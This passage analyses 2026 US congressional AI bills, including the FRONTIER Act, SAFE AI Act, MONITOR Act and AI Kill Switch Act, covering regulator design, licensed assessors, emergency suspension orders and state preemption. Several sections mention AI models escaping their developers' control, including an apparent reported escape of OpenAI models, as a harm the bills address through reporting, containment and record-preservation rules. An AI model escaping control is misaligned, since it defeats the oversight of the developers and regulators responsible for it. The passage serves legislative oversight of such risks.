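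| AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363 | A center inside NIST | Testing and standards | Approved by the House Science Committee in June, with no known floor vote |
| AI Kill Switch Act (July) | Developers themselves | Reporting an escape and preserving the records | Introduced in the House, with no known vote |

### From a funded center to a line of definitions

Representative Jay Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill to override state AI laws, according to LawAI, a legal research group. Lori Trahan wrote that Anthropic's announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities persuaded her to join him. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, the two argued that the rules had to survive changes of Congress and administration, and that only a law written by both parties would do so.

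Their June draft would have given CAISSI a firm legal basis by establishing it in statute, and would have authorized $100 million a year for 2027 through 2029 (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*). The center could also have charged fees and paid technical experts more than the normal federal scale allows. The authorized funding is about seven times the center's current $15 million, though the sponsors' Q&A called it "an order of magnitude" more (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). It would exceed the budget of Britain's institute.

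The center's independence would have changed less. The Commerce secretary would have appointed its director, and the summary includes no limit on the secretary's power to dismiss the director.

The July bill gave the regulator much more power but dropped the funding. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) creates its chief regulator, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, in one line of its definitions. The only other detail in that line is that the secretary appoints this person. No provision sets up an office, provides for staff or authorizes a budget. Large developers would pay a fee, but it would cover only the cost of registering them. The bill doesn't mention CAISSI, so the under secretary would have no testers unless the secretary lent some.

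This official would have 180 days to write three sets of rules, a small fraction of the time agencies usually need. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, predicts an "unprepared, underpowered office". The prediction may prove wrong, since Congress could still fund the office through its annual spending bills. But the bill does look hurried. It numbers its definitions but refers to them by letter, so the clause that lets the under secretary adjust who is covered cites provisions that do not exist.

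| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Rulemaking | Licensing of assessors; the center's standards are voluntary | Minimum contents of safety plans, licensing of assessors, and coverage thresholds |
| Access to evidence | Assessors' audit reports | Assessors' unredacted reports and supporting materials, on request |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours to law enforcement if lives are in imminent danger |
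| Emergency power | None | The secretary can suspend a model |
| Money | $100 million a year for three years, plus fees | A fee that covers registration only |
| GAO's role | Reports on the security of model weights, on regulatory obstacles to AI and on data-center cooling | An annual report on the market for private assessors |

Trahan published a summary of a revised bill on November 19, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would create an Office of AI Security under a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary. The office would be protected by statute, and appropriators would have a clear place to direct its funding.

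Senate confirmation is a smaller gain. Senators could ask a nominee to promise to publish test results, or reject someone with close ties to a developer. But the president would choose the nominee and could dismiss the assistant secretary afterward for any reason.

Confirmation might even make it harder to protect the official from dismissal. Congress still has a fair chance of limiting the dismissal of a lower-ranking official whom a department head appoints, and the July bill's under secretary might have qualified for this exception. But the bill contained no such limit, and an official with that much power to write rules would have been a weak candidate for it.

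### Private assessors would do most of the checking

The July bill places duties on three groups of developers. The widest group is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must report serious incidents and publish a report on each new model. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety plan, follow it and pay for an annual audit. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and more than $10 billion in spending must hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO).

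The June draft applied its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so a well-funded laboratory with no products to sell could have avoided them. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong essay, compares the two versions and notes that the July bill narrowed this loophole. A laboratory with less than $50 million in revenue would still avoid the safety plan and the audit.

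The under secretary may raise these thresholds but not lower them. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computation, which has been the trend, the regulator would need a new law to cover them.

To get a license, an IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan for how it will judge developers. The under secretary must reject an inadequate plan and must revoke the license if the IVO's methods become obsolete. A licensed IVO checks a developer's safety plan, its management and its handling of known dangers, including those from models the developer uses only internally.

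The assessor reports at least every six months and sends each report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't negotiate over the wording before the government sees it. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the assessor has another seven days to decide whether the fixes are adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy. If the under secretary or a prosecutor thinks the redactions go too far, the under secretary reviews them.

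The assessor's legal right to the developer's records, staff and systems gives the regulator better evidence than CAISI has now. The government could also read the assessor's working papers. But the bill gives the under secretary no subpoena power and no right to test a model, so the quality of the evidence depends on the assessors.

Two features could make the assessors too lenient. Each developer would choose its own assessor, much as banks chose the agencies that rated their securities, and the bill leaves most safeguards against conflicts of interest to the under secretary's rules. Assessors would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim could prove willful misconduct, so the main penalty for careless work would be losing their license. The sponsors may have feared that nobody would take the job without immunity, since one failure could bankrupt an assessor.

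The assessors must also decide whether a developer has reduced its risks to an "acceptable" level, which the bill defines as one where a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. That is a value judgment rather than a technical finding. The under secretary could set minimum requirements for assessments, but a private firm would make that judgment first.

Enforcement depends only partly on the president. The U.S. attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million a day in federal court, and so can any state attorney general who signs up to receive the reports. A president who favored a developer could not dismiss a state attorney general. But a federal lawsuit over the same violation would put the state's case on hold, and a binding decision in the federal case could end it. The Justice Department could therefore protect a favored developer by suing first and asking for little.

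### How an emergency order would work

The Commerce secretary, rather than the under secretary, could suspend a model's development, its release or the company's own use of it if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Under the bill, the model must pose a risk of contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of a few listed ways, such as the model helping to make a weapon or escaping its developer's control.

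Suppose an assessor concludes on February 26 that a model poses such a risk. The assessor has 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary, who can also act without a referral. On March 1 the secretary serves a provisional order on the developer. Normally the secretary must first offer the developer a chance to fix the problem, but the secretary can skip this step if the danger is too close to wait, and must then explain why in writing. The order takes effect at once, and congressional committees must receive a copy within three days.

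The developer has until March 11 to ask for a hearing. The secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days, by April 10 at the latest. At the hearing, the secretary has to show the developer the evidence and prove that it supports the order. But the secretary can choose the hearing officer, which makes the hearing less independent than a trial.

A provisional order expires after 45 days, here on April 15, or sooner if the secretary decides the hearing early. To keep the restrictions in place, the secretary must issue a final order before then, with a written finding that sets out the facts. A final order issued on April 10 would last 90 days, until July 9. The secretary could renew it repeatedly, but each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at that date. If the provisional order expired first, the secretary could not issue another one without materially different facts.

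Judges could hear only constitutional objections until there was a final order. After that, the developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a schedule within 10 days. The judge could overturn an order that was arbitrary or unlawful, but the order would stay in force during the case unless the judge paused it. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

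For a developer, 45 days without an ordinary appeal is a long time, since a leading model may be overtaken within months, but the delay is reasonable if the danger is real. The greater weakness is that nobody could make the secretary act. An assessor who makes a referral is only asking the secretary to consider an order, and the secretary must consult the under secretary but can ignore the advice. A president who wanted the model on sale could tell the secretary to do nothing. State attorneys general who had signed up would see the referral, so keeping it secret would be difficult, but they could not issue an order themselves.

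The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If Commerce again used export controls, as it did against Mythos and Fable, and gave such a risk as its reason, the developer could ask a court to declare the restriction unenforceable. Officials would probably reply that they had a different reason, such as keeping the technology from foreign users, and a judge would have to decide whether to believe them.

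### The dispute over state laws

The June draft would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years. It drew opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Charlie Bullock of LawAI thought it was the best federal framework yet proposed, but that it would do more harm than good because of its effect on the states.

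The July bill narrowed the ban to the subjects it covers: safety disclosures, outside audits and incident reports. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* names laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. The change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, according to Trahan's office. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, still objected to the remaining ban and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. The June draft had protected whistleblowers from retaliation. Under the July bill, an employee could still report an incident confidentially, as any member of the public could, but would have no new protection against being fired for it.

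In September a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media wrote to Senate leaders asking for mandatory standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further than Congress (ARI, 2026). The July bill would only partly meet the first request, because developers would write their own safety plans and choose their own danger thresholds within the under secretary's minimum requirements.

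Whether federal law blocks state AI laws also affects how much the choice of branch matters. If the only federal regulator answers to the president, state officials are the regulators most able to act when the president prefers not to, and blocking their laws would remove that backup. By December the sponsors had changed their position on this considerably. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Trahan's revision, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act all leave stronger state laws in place.

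### The newer and narrower bills

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and had turned it into a discussion draft by December 4. Maloy is a Republican and the other two are Democrats, and Jacobs' office presents the plan as a bipartisan effort in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Hashim and colleagues rank the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, as the strongest bills so far, and consider Trahan's revision the least prescriptive of the three.

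The MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model, whereas the July bill lets a developer release a model unless the secretary finds an imminent catastrophe. An agency could less easily undermine a license requirement by doing nothing, because a model would stay off the market until somebody approved it. The requirement would also give the president more influence over developers, since Commerce could approve models from the president's friends while delaying those from critics.

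Hashim and colleagues think Schiff's bill would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. They report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. A statute could make such demands last beyond this presidency and give developers a way to challenge them.

H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, is much more modest and has gone further in Congress. The text before the House Science Committee (2026) would give the Commerce secretary 60 days to set up a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST. It authorizes $120 million over six years, compared with the June draft's $300 million over three. The bill would give the center a basis in statute but would not make it a regulator.

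The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and a Republican colleague, includes a duty to preserve records, which July's FRONTIER Act lacks. The FRONTIER Act would have required OpenAI to report its models' escape within 72 hours, but it would not have stopped the company's computers from deleting the logs.

Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted to add rules on containing models and hoped for a committee vote in September, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) shows the two Democrats pressing for action that month too. As of early September, *US HB9925* (LegiScan, 2026) listed no action after the bill's referral to committee on July 23. The bill had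 three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, which may help it return in the next Congress, when Democrats will have more control over the schedule.

### Does anyone still propose a commission?

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, came closest in July. His bill would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026). It defines a frontier model by its ability to do dangerous tasks rather than by the computation used to train it, which avoids the other July bill's problem with fixed thresholds. But the definitions also refer to the Commerce secretary and NIST, so the board would probably work with Commerce rather than replace it.

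Commissions were more popular a few years ago. In 2022 Senator Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, proposed a five-member commission to regulate digital platforms, and he revised the bill the next year to cover AI more clearly. In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, called for an independent body to license developers of advanced models. By 2025 the two wanted to put a mandatory testing program in the Energy Department.

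U.S. senators had already proposed a single office rather than a commission in a 2024 bill. The Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office, housed in the Commerce Department, would have overseen frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing power.

*Trump v. Slaughter* has since removed the main reason to prefer a commission. A department can also start work sooner, because it already has lawyers, buildings and a budget.

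### A select committee in the Senate

A proposed Senate select committee on AI would change Congress's own oversight without creating a regulator. Either chamber can set up a select committee by passing a resolution, without the agreement of the other chamber or the president. The president could not dismiss its members or staff.

Responsibility for AI is now divided among many congressional committees. The FRONTIER Act alone went to two in the House, and in the Senate AI concerns the committees that handle commerce, the courts, defense and intelligence. No single committee has much reason to hire people who can interpret a model's test results. In 1976, the Senate responded to a similar problem with the spy agencies by creating a Select Committee on Intelligence with its own security-cleared staff. That committee reserves seats for members of several other committees, and the majority party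 has only one more seat than the minority.

An AI committee would need subpoena power, which the Senate could grant in the resolution. The committee could then enforce its subpoenas against companies more easily than a House committee. It could also question Commerce officials about an emergency order or a referral that the secretary had ignored. But the majority party could decline to investigate a company it liked.

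In a smaller step, 26 House members launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus on November 19 (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). Seven are Republicans, a notable number given the White House's opposition to regulating AI. The caucus is an informal group with no subpoena power, but its members plan to bring in developers and outside experts for briefings when an incident occurs.
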